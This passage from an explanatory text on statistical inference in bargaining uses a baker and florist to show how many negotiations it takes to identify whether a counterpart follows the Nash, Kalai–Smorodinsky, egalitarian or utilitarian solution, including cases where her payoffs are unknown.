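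More offers would make the mistake worse, because when the truth isn't among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on whichever candidates are closest to it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves this result. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the candidate. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, this is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which this kind of convergence needs additional assumptions, and begins to extend the results to observations that follow different distributions, as offers from different games do.

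*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) finds that, when learners' own actions affect what they observe, the closest candidate depends on how often they take each action. The baker's actions are his choices of game. A utilitarian florist demands nothing in Game 4, where the closest prescription is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's 12, but matches the Nash solution in Game 5. If they play only these two games, the baker will become certain that she follows the Nash solution when fewer than about 24% of their negotiations are Game 4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when more are.

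Albrecht and colleagues explain that the posterior can't show whether any type on the list fits the counterpart well. It measures only how likely each type is relative to the others, so a type can have a high posterior just because the others fit worse.

### Detecting a wrong list

One remedy is to add a catch-all candidate, a florist who is equally likely to demand any whole number from 0 to 30. Suppose the observer gives this candidate a prior probability of 10% and each solution 30%. If the equal-loss florist plays the three games repeatedly and the observer assumes a σ of 2, the catch-all's probability rises to 42% after the first round and 78% after the third. With a σ of 5, it falls to 6% after the first round and keeps falling, because errors of 5 are then unremarkable and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fits well enough. A catch-all therefore works only if the observer has good reason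 to think the noise is small.

In a predictive check, the observer compares the demands with the leading solution's predictions and asks whether the errors look random. This can work even when the noise is large. After four rounds, the equal-loss florist's demands average 15 in Game 3 and 10 in Game 2, both 5 below the Kalai–Smorodinsky prescription. With a σ of 5, an average of four demands has a typical error of only 2.5. The chance that a follower of Kalai–Smorodinsky would average that far below the prescription in both games is about 1 in 2,000.

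Albrecht and colleagues automated a check of this kind. Their program uses the hypothesised type to generate artificial histories, scores how well these and the real history fit the type, and rejects the type if the real history's score is too unusual. It was nearly always right about partners that acted randomly without reacting to the agent. It was worse at rejecting wrong hypotheses about partners that adapted, because the agent's actions might never trigger behaviour that would contradict the hypothesis. Making the agent act randomly helped. One of their scores, which compared only the overall frequencies of actions, did poorly on its own because different behaviours could average out to the same frequencies. The baker should therefore vary the games and check the florist's errors in each separately.

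The observer also needs a rule for when to withhold judgement. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a robot arm that learns what a person wants from demonstrations. The robot estimates the person's objective and precision together. If the most probable precision is below a set threshold for every objective on its list, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. In one test, its objectives covered only efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a laptop, but the demonstration kept a cup away from a person's body. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all its objectives, at the lowest precision available.

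The baker can apply the same rule using σ. The σ that best fits a solution is the square root of its average squared error. For the florist who demanded 27, 19 and 18, this is 2.2 for egalitarian, 3.4 for Nash and 4.8 for Kalai–Smorodinsky. For the equal-loss florist, even the best-fitting solution needs a σ of 4.1. If both florists' demands in Game 1 vary by only about 2, the egalitarian solution plausibly explains the first florist's demands, but none of the three solutions explains the second's. Estimates from three offers are rough, so the baker should leave some margin before rejecting all three solutions.

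Bobu and colleagues point out that a person may want something that none of the robot's hypotheses describes, yet each demonstration may look like a slightly noisy version of one of them. They expect this to happen more often as the list of hypotheses grows, and they think the only remedy is more, and more varied, human input. Adding the equal-loss and utilitarian solutions to the baker's list would fix the two examples here, but any other unlisted rule could then be mistaken for more of the listed ones.

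## How many interactions identification takes

The florist's demands of 27, 19 and 18 left the egalitarian solution with a probability of only 50% when σ was 5. More demands would identify the florist's solution. The number needed depends mainly on how far apart the solutions' prescriptions are compared with the noise. The baker can estimate this number before the first negotiation, which also helps him decide which games are worth playing.

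### What one demand is worth

Suppose the baker has narrowed the florist's solution down to Nash or egalitarian and they play Game 2, where the two prescribe demands of 15 and 20. If her errors follow a bell curve, a demand of x adds

D · (x − c) / σ²

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the egalitarian solution. D is the gap between the two prescribed demands, here 5, and c is the midpoint between them, here 17.5. With a σ of 5, a demand of 22 adds 0.9 and a demand of 16 subtracts 0.3.

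An egalitarian florist's demands average 20, which is D/2 above the midpoint. On average, then, each interaction adds

D² / (2σ²)

This rate of evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Game 2 yields 0.5 nats per interaction in favour of whichever of the two solutions the florist follows. Because the gap and the noise are both squared, doubling the gap quadruples the evidence per interaction, and doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter.

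### When to stop

In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the observer updates the odds between the two solutions after every observation and stops once they reach a level fixed in advance. An observer who accepts a 5% chance of error either way stops at odds of 19 to 1 for either solution, which is 2.94 nats from even odds.

In Game 2, the baker can do this on paper. He subtracts 17.5 from each demand, keeps a running total of the results, and stops when the total reaches 14.7 or −14.7. If the florist demands 19, 23, 16, 22 and 25, his running total is 1.5, 7, 5.5, 10 and 17.5, so he stops after the fifth demand and concludes that she is egalitarian.

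The average length follows from the stopping points. The evidence ends at 2.94 nats in the right direction 95% of the time and in the wrong direction 5% of the time, for an average of 0.9 × 2.94, or about 2.65. Dividing by the information per interaction gives

5.3 · σ² / D²

which in Game 2 is about 5 interactions.

If the baker had to fix the number of negotiations in advance, he would need 11 to get the same error rates. According to *Sequential analysis* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the sequential test needs at most 17/30 as many observations as the best fixed-length test when both error rates are 3% or less. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

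The formula slightly underestimates the number of interactions because it assumes that the evidence stops exactly at 2.94 nats, and the last demand usually takes it past that point. With a threshold of 19 to 1, a test in Game 2 takes about 7 interactions on average and has an error rate of about 3%. Lowering the threshold to about 11 to 1 brings the error rate back up to 5% and shortens the average test to between 5 and 6 interactions. Test length varies a lot, and at 19 to 1 roughly one test in five lasts more than ten interactions.

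### The count for each game

The next table applies the formula to every pair of solutions, with the florist as player 2 and a σ of 5 in her own payoff units.

| Game | Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash or egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | never |
| 2 | never | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | never | 1.3 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | never |

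The choice of game matters more than how many interactions the baker is willing to have or how sure the baker wants to be. Telling Nash from Kalai–Smorodinsky takes about 15 interactions in Game 4, where the two solutions differ by 3, but only one or two in Game 3, where they differ by 10. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% raises the number of interactions needed by only 70%.

Noise has a larger effect. In Game 2, the count is 1.3 if σ is 2.5, 5.3 if σ is 5, and 21 if σ is 10. Underestimating the noise makes the test stop too soon. If the baker assumes a σ of 2.5 when it is really 5, he stops after about two demands and picks the wrong solution about 21% of the time, while believing that his error rate is 5%.

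These counts also assume that the florist's errors are equally large in payoff in every game, but they may instead be equally large in hours. Suppose her σ is 5 hours in every game. In Games 2, 4 and 5 an hour is worth only half a unit of payoff to her, so her σ in payoff is 2.5 and the counts for those games fall to a quarter of the table's values. Game 2 then takes as few interactions as Game 3. The change is even greater in the earlier game where she earned 2 euros an hour and claimed 30, 40 or 50 hours. Neighbouring solutions there differ by 10 hours but only 2 units of payoff, so telling them apart takes one or two interactions if σ is 5 hours and about 33 if it is 5 units of payoff. The baker can find out which kind of error the florist makes by checking whether her demands, measured in payoff, vary half as much in Game 2 as in Game 1.

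Limits on demands also affect how many are needed. In Game 3, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both prescribe 30 for the florist, the most she can get. If the bell curve stops there, one demand provides 1.1 nats when she follows the Nash solution and 1.4 when she follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, instead of 2. The number of demands needed then rises from 1.3 to around 2. If she is player 1 instead, neither prescription is at her limit, and one demand again provides 2 nats.

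With three candidates, the baker has to rule out two rivals to the true solution. If all three start with equal priors and he plays Game 5 with a florist who follows the Nash solution, the other two make the same prediction and together begin with twice the probability of hers. Overcoming that takes an extra log 2, or about 0.7 nats, of evidence, which adds one or two interactions. A much longer list takes more interactions. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares 526 candidate utility functions as models of how people learn what others value from their choices. If the baker gave equal priors to that many solutions, and each rival were half a nat per interaction from the true one, he would need about 18 interactions instead of 7. Most rivals on a real list would be further from the true solution, so he could rule them out sooner.

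### Choosing the next game

The baker can switch from one game to another. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, reprinted 1992), first published in 1959, begins with a scientist who runs tentative experiments and uses the impression they leave to design more informative ones. Herman Chernoff, a statistician, turned this into a rule, under which the scientist finds the hypothesis that currently looks most likely and then runs the experiment that best separates it from its closest rival.

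This is because the closest rival determines how long the test takes, as Chernoff (1973) explained in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*. If the evidence against one rival grows by 2 nats per interaction and the evidence against the other by 0.2, the observer spends nearly all his time ruling out the second. For each possible leader, the table below gives the information per interaction against the rival that is harder to rule out.

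| Current leader | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

So the baker should play Game 5 while Nash leads, Game 3 while Kalai–Smorodinsky leads and Game 2 while egalitarian leads. In each of these games, the leading solution prescribes one demand and the other two both prescribe another. Game 4 ties with Game 2 in the last row, but only if the florist can mistakenly demand more than the solution prescribes. The egalitarian demand in Game 4 is her limit of 20, and if the bell curve stops there, the information from Game 4 falls to 0.22 nats, so Game 2 is the better choice.

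Game 4 is the only one of the five games that separates all three solutions, but repeating it is a slow way to identify which one the counterpart follows. Its three prescriptions, 12, 15 and 20, lie within a range of 20, so two of them are bound to be close together. If the baker instead plays nine negotiations, one of Game 3 and four each of Games 2 and 5, every pair of solutions is separated by 4 nats. Nine rounds of Game 4 would separate Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky by only 1.6 nats.

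Chernoff's rule allows such mixtures. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes Chernoff's measure of information as the value of a zero-sum game. In the stall example, the baker would choose how often to play each game, and an imaginary opponent would choose the rival hypothesis that this mixture separates least well from the true one. Chernoff showed that when interactions cost little compared with a mistake, his rule is close to the best possible, in the sense that a procedure that does better for one hypothesis must do far worse for another. If some interactions cost more than others, the observer should compare information per unit of cost. If the baker had only Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian left to tell apart, Game 3 would be worth up to four times the price of Game 2.

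That result is less reassuring for a test of five or ten interactions. Chernoff wrote that the approach is very coarse for moderate samples, because it relies on the leading hypothesis as much after a few observations as after many. He reports simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot on two problems: finding the one odd coin in a group and matching three populations to three known averages. At error rates of about 5%, a rival method by Box and Hill needed fewer observations. Chernoff's rule apparently chose some uninformative experiments early on.

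*Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) offers one remedy. In the first phase of its procedure, the observer uses a mixture of experiments that separates every pair of hypotheses, like the nine negotiations above. He switches to Chernoff's rule only when the probability of one hypothesis passes a threshold above 50%. The procedure also doesn't need the assumption in Chernoff's original proof that every experiment separates every pair, which is false for Games 2, 3 and 5. If a wrong verdict is as bad as L interactions, the observer stops when the most probable hypothesis reaches a probability of 1 − 1/L. A baker who would give up 20 negotiations to avoid a mistake should stop at 95%.

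Another approach, which Chernoff credits to Lindley, is to pick the experiment that should reduce the observer's uncertainty most. With equal priors, that experiment is Game 3. If the florist's first demands are near 20, the baker will soon be fairly sure that she follows Kalai–Smorodinsky. If they are near 30, he will have mostly ruled that solution out and will need another five or so interactions, in Game 2 or Game 5, to decide between the other two.

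### Learning a welfare function from decisions

The counts so far rest on a short list of solutions. Computer scientists have studied a related problem in which the list is infinite. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask whether a learner can recover a policy maker's idea of fairness from past decisions, such as health officials' choices about closing schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. They assume that the policy maker scores each option with a weighted power mean of the utilities u it gives to d people:

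M = (w1·u1^p + … + wd·ud^p)^(1/p)

The weights w add up to 1 and determine how much each person counts. The power p represents how much the policy maker cares about inequality. At p = 1, the score is the weighted sum of utilities, which is the utilitarian rule. As p approaches 0, the score becomes the weighted product used by the Nash solution, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the smallest utility, which is the egalitarian score. If utilities are gains over disagreement, varying p therefore covers two of the three bargaining solutions, Nash and egalitarian, and all the rules between them.

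The learner sees either a welfare score for each option or only which of two options the policy maker prefers. Pardeshi and colleagues proved how fast the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows, ignoring constant factors.

| What the learner sees | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | ξ² | ξ²·d·log d |
| Comparisons without errors | log d | d·log d |
| Comparisons, each wrong with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d·log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
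| Comparisons with logistic noise | τ²·κ² | τ²·κ²·d·log d |

Here ξ is the highest possible utility times the range of utilities, and κ is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest utility to the lowest. In the last row, close comparisons go wrong more often than easy ones, as under the logit rule, and τ is the highest precision the learner allows for. In the third row, the number of comparisons the learner needs rises quickly with the rate of random errors. It needs four times as many if a quarter of the comparisons are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong.

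These bounds show how learning scales, but they are far too loose to estimate how many examples are needed. With two people, known weights and no errors, the formula behind the second row requires about seven million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a rule within 5 percentage points of the best one in the family. The guarantee must hold however uninformative the examples are, whereas the baker chooses his games and has only three candidates.

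The bounds also concern how well the learned rule predicts judgements, not whether it has the right p. A learner who sees only symmetric problems like Game 1 could predict every choice without knowing whether the policy maker is egalitarian.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested an algorithm on utilities from a real food charity, which earlier researchers had modelled for 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. The options were hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. Pardeshi's team simulated the decisions using a p and weights they had chosen. The algorithm tried many values of p and fitted the weights for each. Given noisy welfare scores and a true p of 2.72, its estimates of p and the weights improved with more examples and less noise. Given only comparisons and a true p of −1.62, its estimates of p varied more. The team suggests that changing p affects the fit less when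 p is negative, and the estimates were steadier when they repeated the test with a p of 1.62.

That is awkward for bargaining, because every rule between Nash and egalitarian has a negative p. In Game 2 with equal weights, the florist would demand 15 at p = 0, 17.6 at p = −1, 19.2 at p = −5 and 20 in the egalitarian limit. Telling the last two apart with a σ of 5 would take more than 200 interactions. Wald's test would also fail for a florist with a p of −1, since her average demand is almost exactly at the midpoint between Nash and egalitarian. The test would still end, usually within a dozen or so interactions, but it would choose between the two rules almost at random.

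The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not in the power-mean family. A power mean scores an agreement using only its utilities, so it ranks any two agreements the same way whatever else is available. A florist who follows Kalai–Smorodinsky picks (30, 15) in Game 2 and (36, 12) in Game 4, although both agreements are available in both games, and no fixed score can rank each above the other.

A learner restricted to power means might not notice that the counterpart's solution lies outside that family. If it sees only Game 4 and doesn't know the weights, it can explain (36, 12) perfectly as a weighted Nash solution that gives the baker a weight of 0.6. Across Games 2 to 5, though, the baker's weight would have to change with the council's limits, from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.6 and 0.33. The learner could include the solution by dividing each party's gain by its best attainable gain and then taking the smallest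 result, but it would have to recalculate these rescaled utilities for every new problem. The functions that *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) presents to machine-learning researchers, including the sum, the geometric mean and the minimum, have the same limitation because they too take only utilities as inputs.

Related work in 2026 has mostly studied a neighbouring problem, how to learn what many people want when each of them answers very few questions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows that one question per voter is enough to estimate a candidate's average utility, with the number of voters needed growing in proportion to the number of features describing the candidates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that one comparison per person can't support more egalitarian goals, such as maximising the product of utilities, but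 that two can under mild conditions, because they reveal how different types of voter are distributed. The parallel with bargaining is loose, since these methods infer voters' preferences and apply a rule chosen in advance. Still, two answers from one person can reveal more than one answer from each of two people. One trader's demands in both roles can separate the solution she follows from the padding in her demands, which single demands from two traders can't do.

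### What makes it take longer

The counts assume that each demand brings a fresh, independent error. Chernoff notes that most of the theory makes this assumption, and contrasts it with medical diagnosis, where repeating a test on the same patient is useless except to correct for errors in the test. Repeated offers within one negotiation are closer to the second case. If the errors of any two offers have a correlation of r, then n offers are worth only

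n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent ones. With an r of 0.5, ten offers are worth 1.8, and no number of offers is worth more than 2. A single negotiation over Game 2 could then never yield more than 1 nat, so the baker would need about three separate negotiations to reach 2.65, however long each one lasted.

Constant padding adds little to the number of interactions needed if the baker sees the florist in both roles. In Game 2, one demand in each role gives him 2.5 nats in total if he knows that she doesn't pad. If he doesn't know whether she pads, and uses only the difference between the two demands, he gets 2.25 nats.

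Padding that drifts is worse because it no longer cancels. Suppose it changes randomly from one negotiation to the next, typically by 5. The difference between two consecutive demands then gives 1.5 nats, compared with less than 0.4 for demands ten negotiations apart. The baker should therefore alternate the roles rather than finish with one before starting the other. If he suspects a steady trend, such as the florist padding a little less each month, he can have her play as player 2, 1, 1 and 2, in that order. The trend then affects both roles equally and cancels out.

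A partner who adapts may also never provide enough evidence to identify her solution. Suppose an egalitarian florist finds that the baker keeps insisting on the Nash agreement in Game 2, and each month she closes a tenth of the remaining distance between her demand and 15. Her average demand is 20 in the first month, 19.5 in the second and 19.05 in the third. Even if the baker knows exactly how she adapts, all her future demands together provide only about 2.6 nats of evidence, half of it in the first three or four months, and he needs 2.94. If he doesn't know, his evidence for the egalitarian solution peaks at an average of 1.7 nats after seven demands. From the eighth month on, her average demand is below 17.5, and each new demand makes her look more like she follows the Nash solution.

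## When the counterpart's payoffs are unknown

So far, the baker has known what every agreement was worth to both traders. In practice, he may see only how many euros or hours the florist asks for, not how much she values them. He needs those values to work out which agreement each solution would select, because bargaining theory selects agreements by their utilities alone, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out. If he guesses the florist's utilities wrong, he may mistake which solution she follows.

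Suppose the council refunds the traders 60 euros in cash, but only if they agree on how to share it. The florist asks for 20 and leaves the baker 40. If her utility is the square root of her money and his is proportional to his money, this is the Nash solution, because √x2 · (60 − x2) is largest at x2 = 20. If both utilities are proportional to money but a euro is worth twice as much to her as to him, it is the egalitarian solution, because her 20 euros are worth as much as his 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives this division if his utility is proportional to his money and hers is her money raised to the power 0.37.

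If the baker assumed that a euro was worth the same to both of them, he would expect a demand of 30 under all three solutions and might think she is simply generous. In *Learning from a Piece of Pie*, Chiappori and Donni (2006) criticise tests of the Nash solution for this kind of assumption. When such a test fails, the Nash solution may be wrong, or the only error may be in the assumption about utility.

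### What divisions of money can show

In *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, Chambers and Echenique (2014) worked out what an observer can learn without knowing the parties' utility functions. The observer sees a finite number of negotiations over money and knows how much each party received in each one, and how much each would have received without a deal. The utility functions can differ between the parties but stay the same across negotiations.

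Their main theorem applies when the disagreement point is the same in every negotiation and for every party, so it can be set to zero. It allows any smooth utility functions in which more money is always better, each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, and the first tiny amount of money is extremely valuable. Under these conditions, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian solutions can explain exactly the same data sets.

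The only test is whether the amounts rise together. If one party receives more in one negotiation than in another, every other party must too, and nobody can receive zero unless everyone does. Each pair in the table lists the baker's amount first.

| Total to share | Passing data set | Failing data set |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | (40, 20) | (40, 20) |
| 90 | (50, 40) | (35, 55) |

The first data set passes even though the florist's fraction of the total rises from a third to 44%. The second fails because the baker's amount falls while the florist's rises, and this counts against all three solutions. The test makes no allowance for noise, so a florist who asks for 20 out of 60 one month and 21 out of 60 the next fails it.

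Every follower of these solutions passes because each solution gives every party more when the total grows. The utilitarian solution equalises the parties' marginal utilities, meaning the value of one more euro to each. If the total grows, someone gets more, so that person's marginal utility falls. Everyone else's must fall too, so they also get more. The same argument works for the Nash solution, which equalises each party's marginal utility divided by their gain. The egalitarian solution equalises the parties' utilities, so one party's utility can't rise unless the others' do.

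For any passing data set, the harder half of the proof constructs utilities that fit it. The parties' utilities are equal at every observed division, and so are their marginal utilities. In the passing data set above, let both marginal utilities be 4 at (40, 20) and 1 at (50, 40). The florist's rise from 20 to 40 euros is then worth between 20 and 80 to her, depending on how quickly her marginal utility falls. The baker's rise from 40 to 50 is worth between 10 and 40 to him. Both ranges include 30, so each rise can be worth 30. If the ranges didn't overlap, raising the marginal utilities at the smaller division would widen them until they did. In the same way, the amounts the traders received in the first negotiation can each be worth 200.

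Both traders now have a utility of 200 at the first division and 230 at the second. Both divisions are utilitarian because the traders' marginal utilities are equal, so moving money between the traders can't raise the sum of their utilities. The divisions are egalitarian because the traders' utilities are equal. They are also Nash solutions, because equal gains with the largest possible sum meet the earlier condition for the Nash and egalitarian solutions to agree. Every negotiation in the proof is built to meet this condition.

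The same utilities work for all three solutions, so the observer can't reject one for requiring stranger preferences than the others. Knowing that the parties have unequal fallbacks doesn't help either if those fallbacks never change. Chambers and Echenique also show that the same single test applies to weighted versions of the solutions.

### Finding Kalai–Smorodinsky without knowing payoffs

The theorem doesn't cover the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility that party could get, but its followers also pass the test. Suppose the total rose and the florist got no more than before. Her highest attainable utility would rise, so her fraction of it would fall. The baker would receive all the extra money. Because each euro adds less utility than the one before, this money would add at least as much utility to his share as to his highest attainable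 utility, so his fraction would not fall. The two fractions would then differ, which the solution doesn't allow. The theorem leaves open whether this solution can also explain every data set that passes the test.

The observer can still identify a Kalai–Smorodinsky follower by limiting what one party can receive, which the theorem's setting doesn't allow for. Suppose the florist asks for 20 of the 60 euros, and the council then rules that the baker can receive at most 40. She repeats her proposal if she follows the Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian solution, because these satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. She asks for more if she follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, because the proposal now gives the baker his best attainable payoff but gives her only part of hers. This holds for any utilities that increase with money, so the limits on hours in the earlier games remain useful when the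 baker doesn't know the florist's payoffs.

### What changing the fallbacks restores

Changing the disagreement point lets an observer distinguish solutions that the theorem doesn't. Suppose the baker gets a fallback of 10 euros. A utilitarian florist still asks for 20, because fallbacks don't affect which division has the largest sum of utilities. Under the Nash and egalitarian solutions she asks for less, whatever the utilities are. The observer can therefore rule out the Nash and egalitarian solutions if her demand stays the same, and the utilitarian solution if it falls.

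Another test can distinguish the Nash solution from the egalitarian one. Suppose the traders have settled on (40, 20) when the council finds another 30 euros for them. They can divide all 90 euros from scratch, or treat (40, 20) as their new disagreement point and divide only the extra 30. An egalitarian florist proposes the same final division either way, because equal gains added to equal gains are still equal. Under the Nash solution, the final division usually depends on the starting point. A florist with square-root utility asks for a total of 30 euros if they start from scratch and about 34 if they start from (40, 20). If her two answers differ by more than her usual random variation, she isn't egalitarian. Matching answers don't rule out the Nash solution, since it also gives the same division both ways when utilities are proportional to money.

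Chambers and Echenique derive a stricter test for egalitarians who assume that everyone has the same utility function. In their example, the parties have fallbacks of 0 and 7 euros in one negotiation and end up with 5 and 8, while in another they have fallbacks of 1 and 3 and end up with 2 and 8. If they gained equally each time, going from 0 to 5 would be worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and going from 1 to 2 as much as going from 3 to 8. But going from 3 to 8 is worth more than going from 7 to 8. By the first equality, it is then also worth more than going from 0 to 5, and so more than going from 1 to 2, which contradicts the second equality. If each extra euro also adds less utility than the one before, a single negotiation can be enough to rule out equal gains. Parties with fallbacks of 0 and 2 who end up with 2 and 3 can't have gained equally, because the first two euros are worth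 more than the third.

### Three approaches to testing the Nash solution

Other economists have asked what evidence would count against the Nash solution when utilities are unknown. They all find that this depends on what the observer knows about the disagreement point.

Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, show that any efficient division can be the Nash solution if the observer knows nothing about the parties' fallbacks, meaning what each would get without an agreement. The observer can suppose that each party's fallback was worth exactly what that party received, so no other agreement was acceptable to both. The same explanation works for any solution that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement.

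To get a real test, they assume that fallbacks don't depend on the total, and that each party has some characteristic that affects only its own payoffs. The observer sees how the division changes with the total and these characteristics. If the florist's fallback improves by one euro, the total must grow by some amount to keep the baker's share unchanged. Under the Nash solution, that amount can depend on the florist's own share and fallback but not on the baker's fallback. The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions also meet this condition, so the test can't distinguish them from Nash. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution generally fails it, because the most the baker could get depends on the florist's fallback as well as his own.

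*On refutability of the Nash bargaining solution* (Carvajal and González, 2014) develops tests for several assumptions about fallbacks, and *Three essays on Bargaining* (González Gómez, 2012) sets them out in detail. An observer who knows the fallback utilities needs at least two negotiations to reject the Nash solution. For example, if the total and the baker's fallback rise from one negotiation to the next while the florist's fallback falls, the baker must receive more under the Nash solution. If the observer knows only one party's fallback utilities and puts no limits on the other's, he can never reject the solution. He can reject it if he assumes that the unknown fallback utilities stay constant, or if he knows the fallbacks in money. One version of the test also allows for noise, by finding the smallest change to the data that would make them pass and asking whether measurement error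 could plausibly be that large.

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, ran an experiment with 116 students at the University of Leuven. Each student picked a favourite drink and snack, then divided nine budgets between the two at varying prices. The researchers then paired the students at random and gave each pair nine joint budgets, each worth the sum of two individual budgets plus ten tokens. A student who rejected the joint plan would fall back on what they had chosen alone.

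Of the 58 pairs, 48 agreed every time. About a quarter of these fitted the Nash solution exactly, while 77% fitted the weaker hypothesis that they wasted nothing. When Cherchye and colleagues allowed for errors of roughly 10%, 92% of the pairs fitted the Nash solution. Even with this allowance, the test rejected at least 96% of randomly generated choices. But they didn't test the egalitarian or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which might also have fitted the same choices.

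| Study | What the observer sees | What he assumes | What he can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiappori and colleagues | How the division varies with the total and each party's characteristics | Fallbacks don't depend on the total, and some characteristics affect only one party | Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian together |
| Carvajal and González | Divisions of money, with or without fallbacks | Utilities are stable, and unseen fallback utilities follow a known pattern, such as staying constant | Nash |
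| Cherchye and colleagues | Prices, joint purchases and what each party buys alone | Utilities are stable | Nash, even when the parties waste nothing |

### The scale confusion

Even if the baker knows both traders' profits in euros, he may not know how the florist compares her euros with his. Suppose she is egalitarian but counts one euro of her own as equal to r euros of his. She then aims for x1 = r·x2. For any single game, some value of r makes this agreement the same as the Nash agreement. The table gives her demands in the five earlier games.

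| Game | Nash | Egalitarian, r = 1 | Egalitarian, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

An egalitarian with an r of 2 makes the same demands as a follower of the Nash solution in Games 2, 4 and 5. When the baker knew that r was 1, he could tell the two solutions apart in any of these games after about five interactions with a σ of 5. If he doesn't know r, he can't rule out this egalitarian in these games, however many interactions he has. He needs Game 1 or 3, where the traders earn the same per hour. Game 1 didn't separate the solutions when he knew the payoffs, but it separates Nash from this egalitarian by 10.

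More generally, let c be the baker's hourly profit divided by the florist's. Without limits on hours, the Nash solution always gives her 30 of the 60 hours. An egalitarian with a fixed r claims

60c / (r + c)

hours, which equals 30 only when c = r. With an r of 2, she claims 20 hours when c is 1, 30 when c is 2, and about 43 when c is 5. She can therefore match the Nash solution at one ratio of profits but not at two.

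This assumes that her rate is fixed in euros. If she instead compares gains in hours, she splits the hours equally whatever they earn, which matches the Nash solution in all five games. To distinguish her rule from the Nash solution, the baker needs a game where the value of an hour changes along the frontier. Suppose they both earn 10 euros an hour, but the florist earns only 5 after her first 20 hours. The Nash solution then gives her 20 hours, while an equal split of hours still gives her 30.

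### Inferring preferences and solution together

The baker can treat the florist's preferences as he treated her noise, by making each combination of a solution and a set of preferences a separate candidate. Suppose he starts with a probability of 50% for Nash, 25% for egalitarian with an r of 1 and 25% for egalitarian with an r of 2. Her demands in four separate negotiations of Game 2 average 15. With a σ of 5, the probabilities become 64%, 4% and 32%. More negotiations of Game 2 could not raise the probability of Nash much above two thirds, because egalitarian with an r of 2 predicts the same demands as Nash in that game. If she then demands 30 in Game 1, the probability of Nash rises to 88%. He would have reached the same probability from the first four demands alone if he had known that r was 1 and had given Nash and egalitarian equal priors.

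Joint inference works here because a second game separates the candidates. If the baker sees only divisions of cash with constant fallbacks and allows any utility functions, every division that fits one of the theorem's three solutions also fits the other two. His posterior may still favour one solution, but only because his prior made the utilities required by that solution more plausible. He should repeat the calculation with different priors over utilities before he trusts the result.

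Economists often assume the solution and infer the preferences. Chiappori and Donni prove that this can work under the same kinds of restrictions that make the Nash solution testable. If one party's utility is proportional to money, as it might be for a profit-maximising employer, an observer can infer the shape of the other party's utility from how the division varies. If some payments affect only the fallbacks, the observer can infer both parties' utilities from the divisions, unless the utilities have a particular exponential form. But an observer who assumed the egalitarian solution could infer different utilities from the same divisions, so utilities recovered this way aren't independent evidence that the florist follows Nash.

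### What a negotiating program can learn from bids

Programs that negotiate over several issues at once often estimate the other side's priorities from its bids. A simple method counts how often the other side changes its position on each issue. If the florist insists on Saturdays in all ten of her bids but gives up the corner pitch in six, the program infers that Saturdays matter more to her. A Bayesian method starts with a list of possible priorities and an assumption about how quickly she concedes. It then assigns higher probability to the priorities under which her bids lose value for her at about that pace.

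Both methods can recover roughly how she ranks and weights the issues. They assume that she starts near her own favourite deal and concedes the least important things first. A florist who opens with the agreement she considers fair and then repeats it breaks that assumption. Because her bids never change, the counting method can't distinguish important issues from unimportant ones.

Bids also don't show how her gains compare with the baker's. Programs commonly put each party's utility on its own scale from 0 to 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on these scales, but the egalitarian solution does. If 0 is disagreement and 1 is each party's best attainable payoff, equal gains on these scales are equal fractions of the parties' best gains. The egalitarian solution is then the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every game, so the program can't distinguish them.

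### Which extra information helps most

The baker could ask the florist what she values, watch what she chooses when she is alone, or see how she chooses between lotteries. Lotteries help most with this problem.

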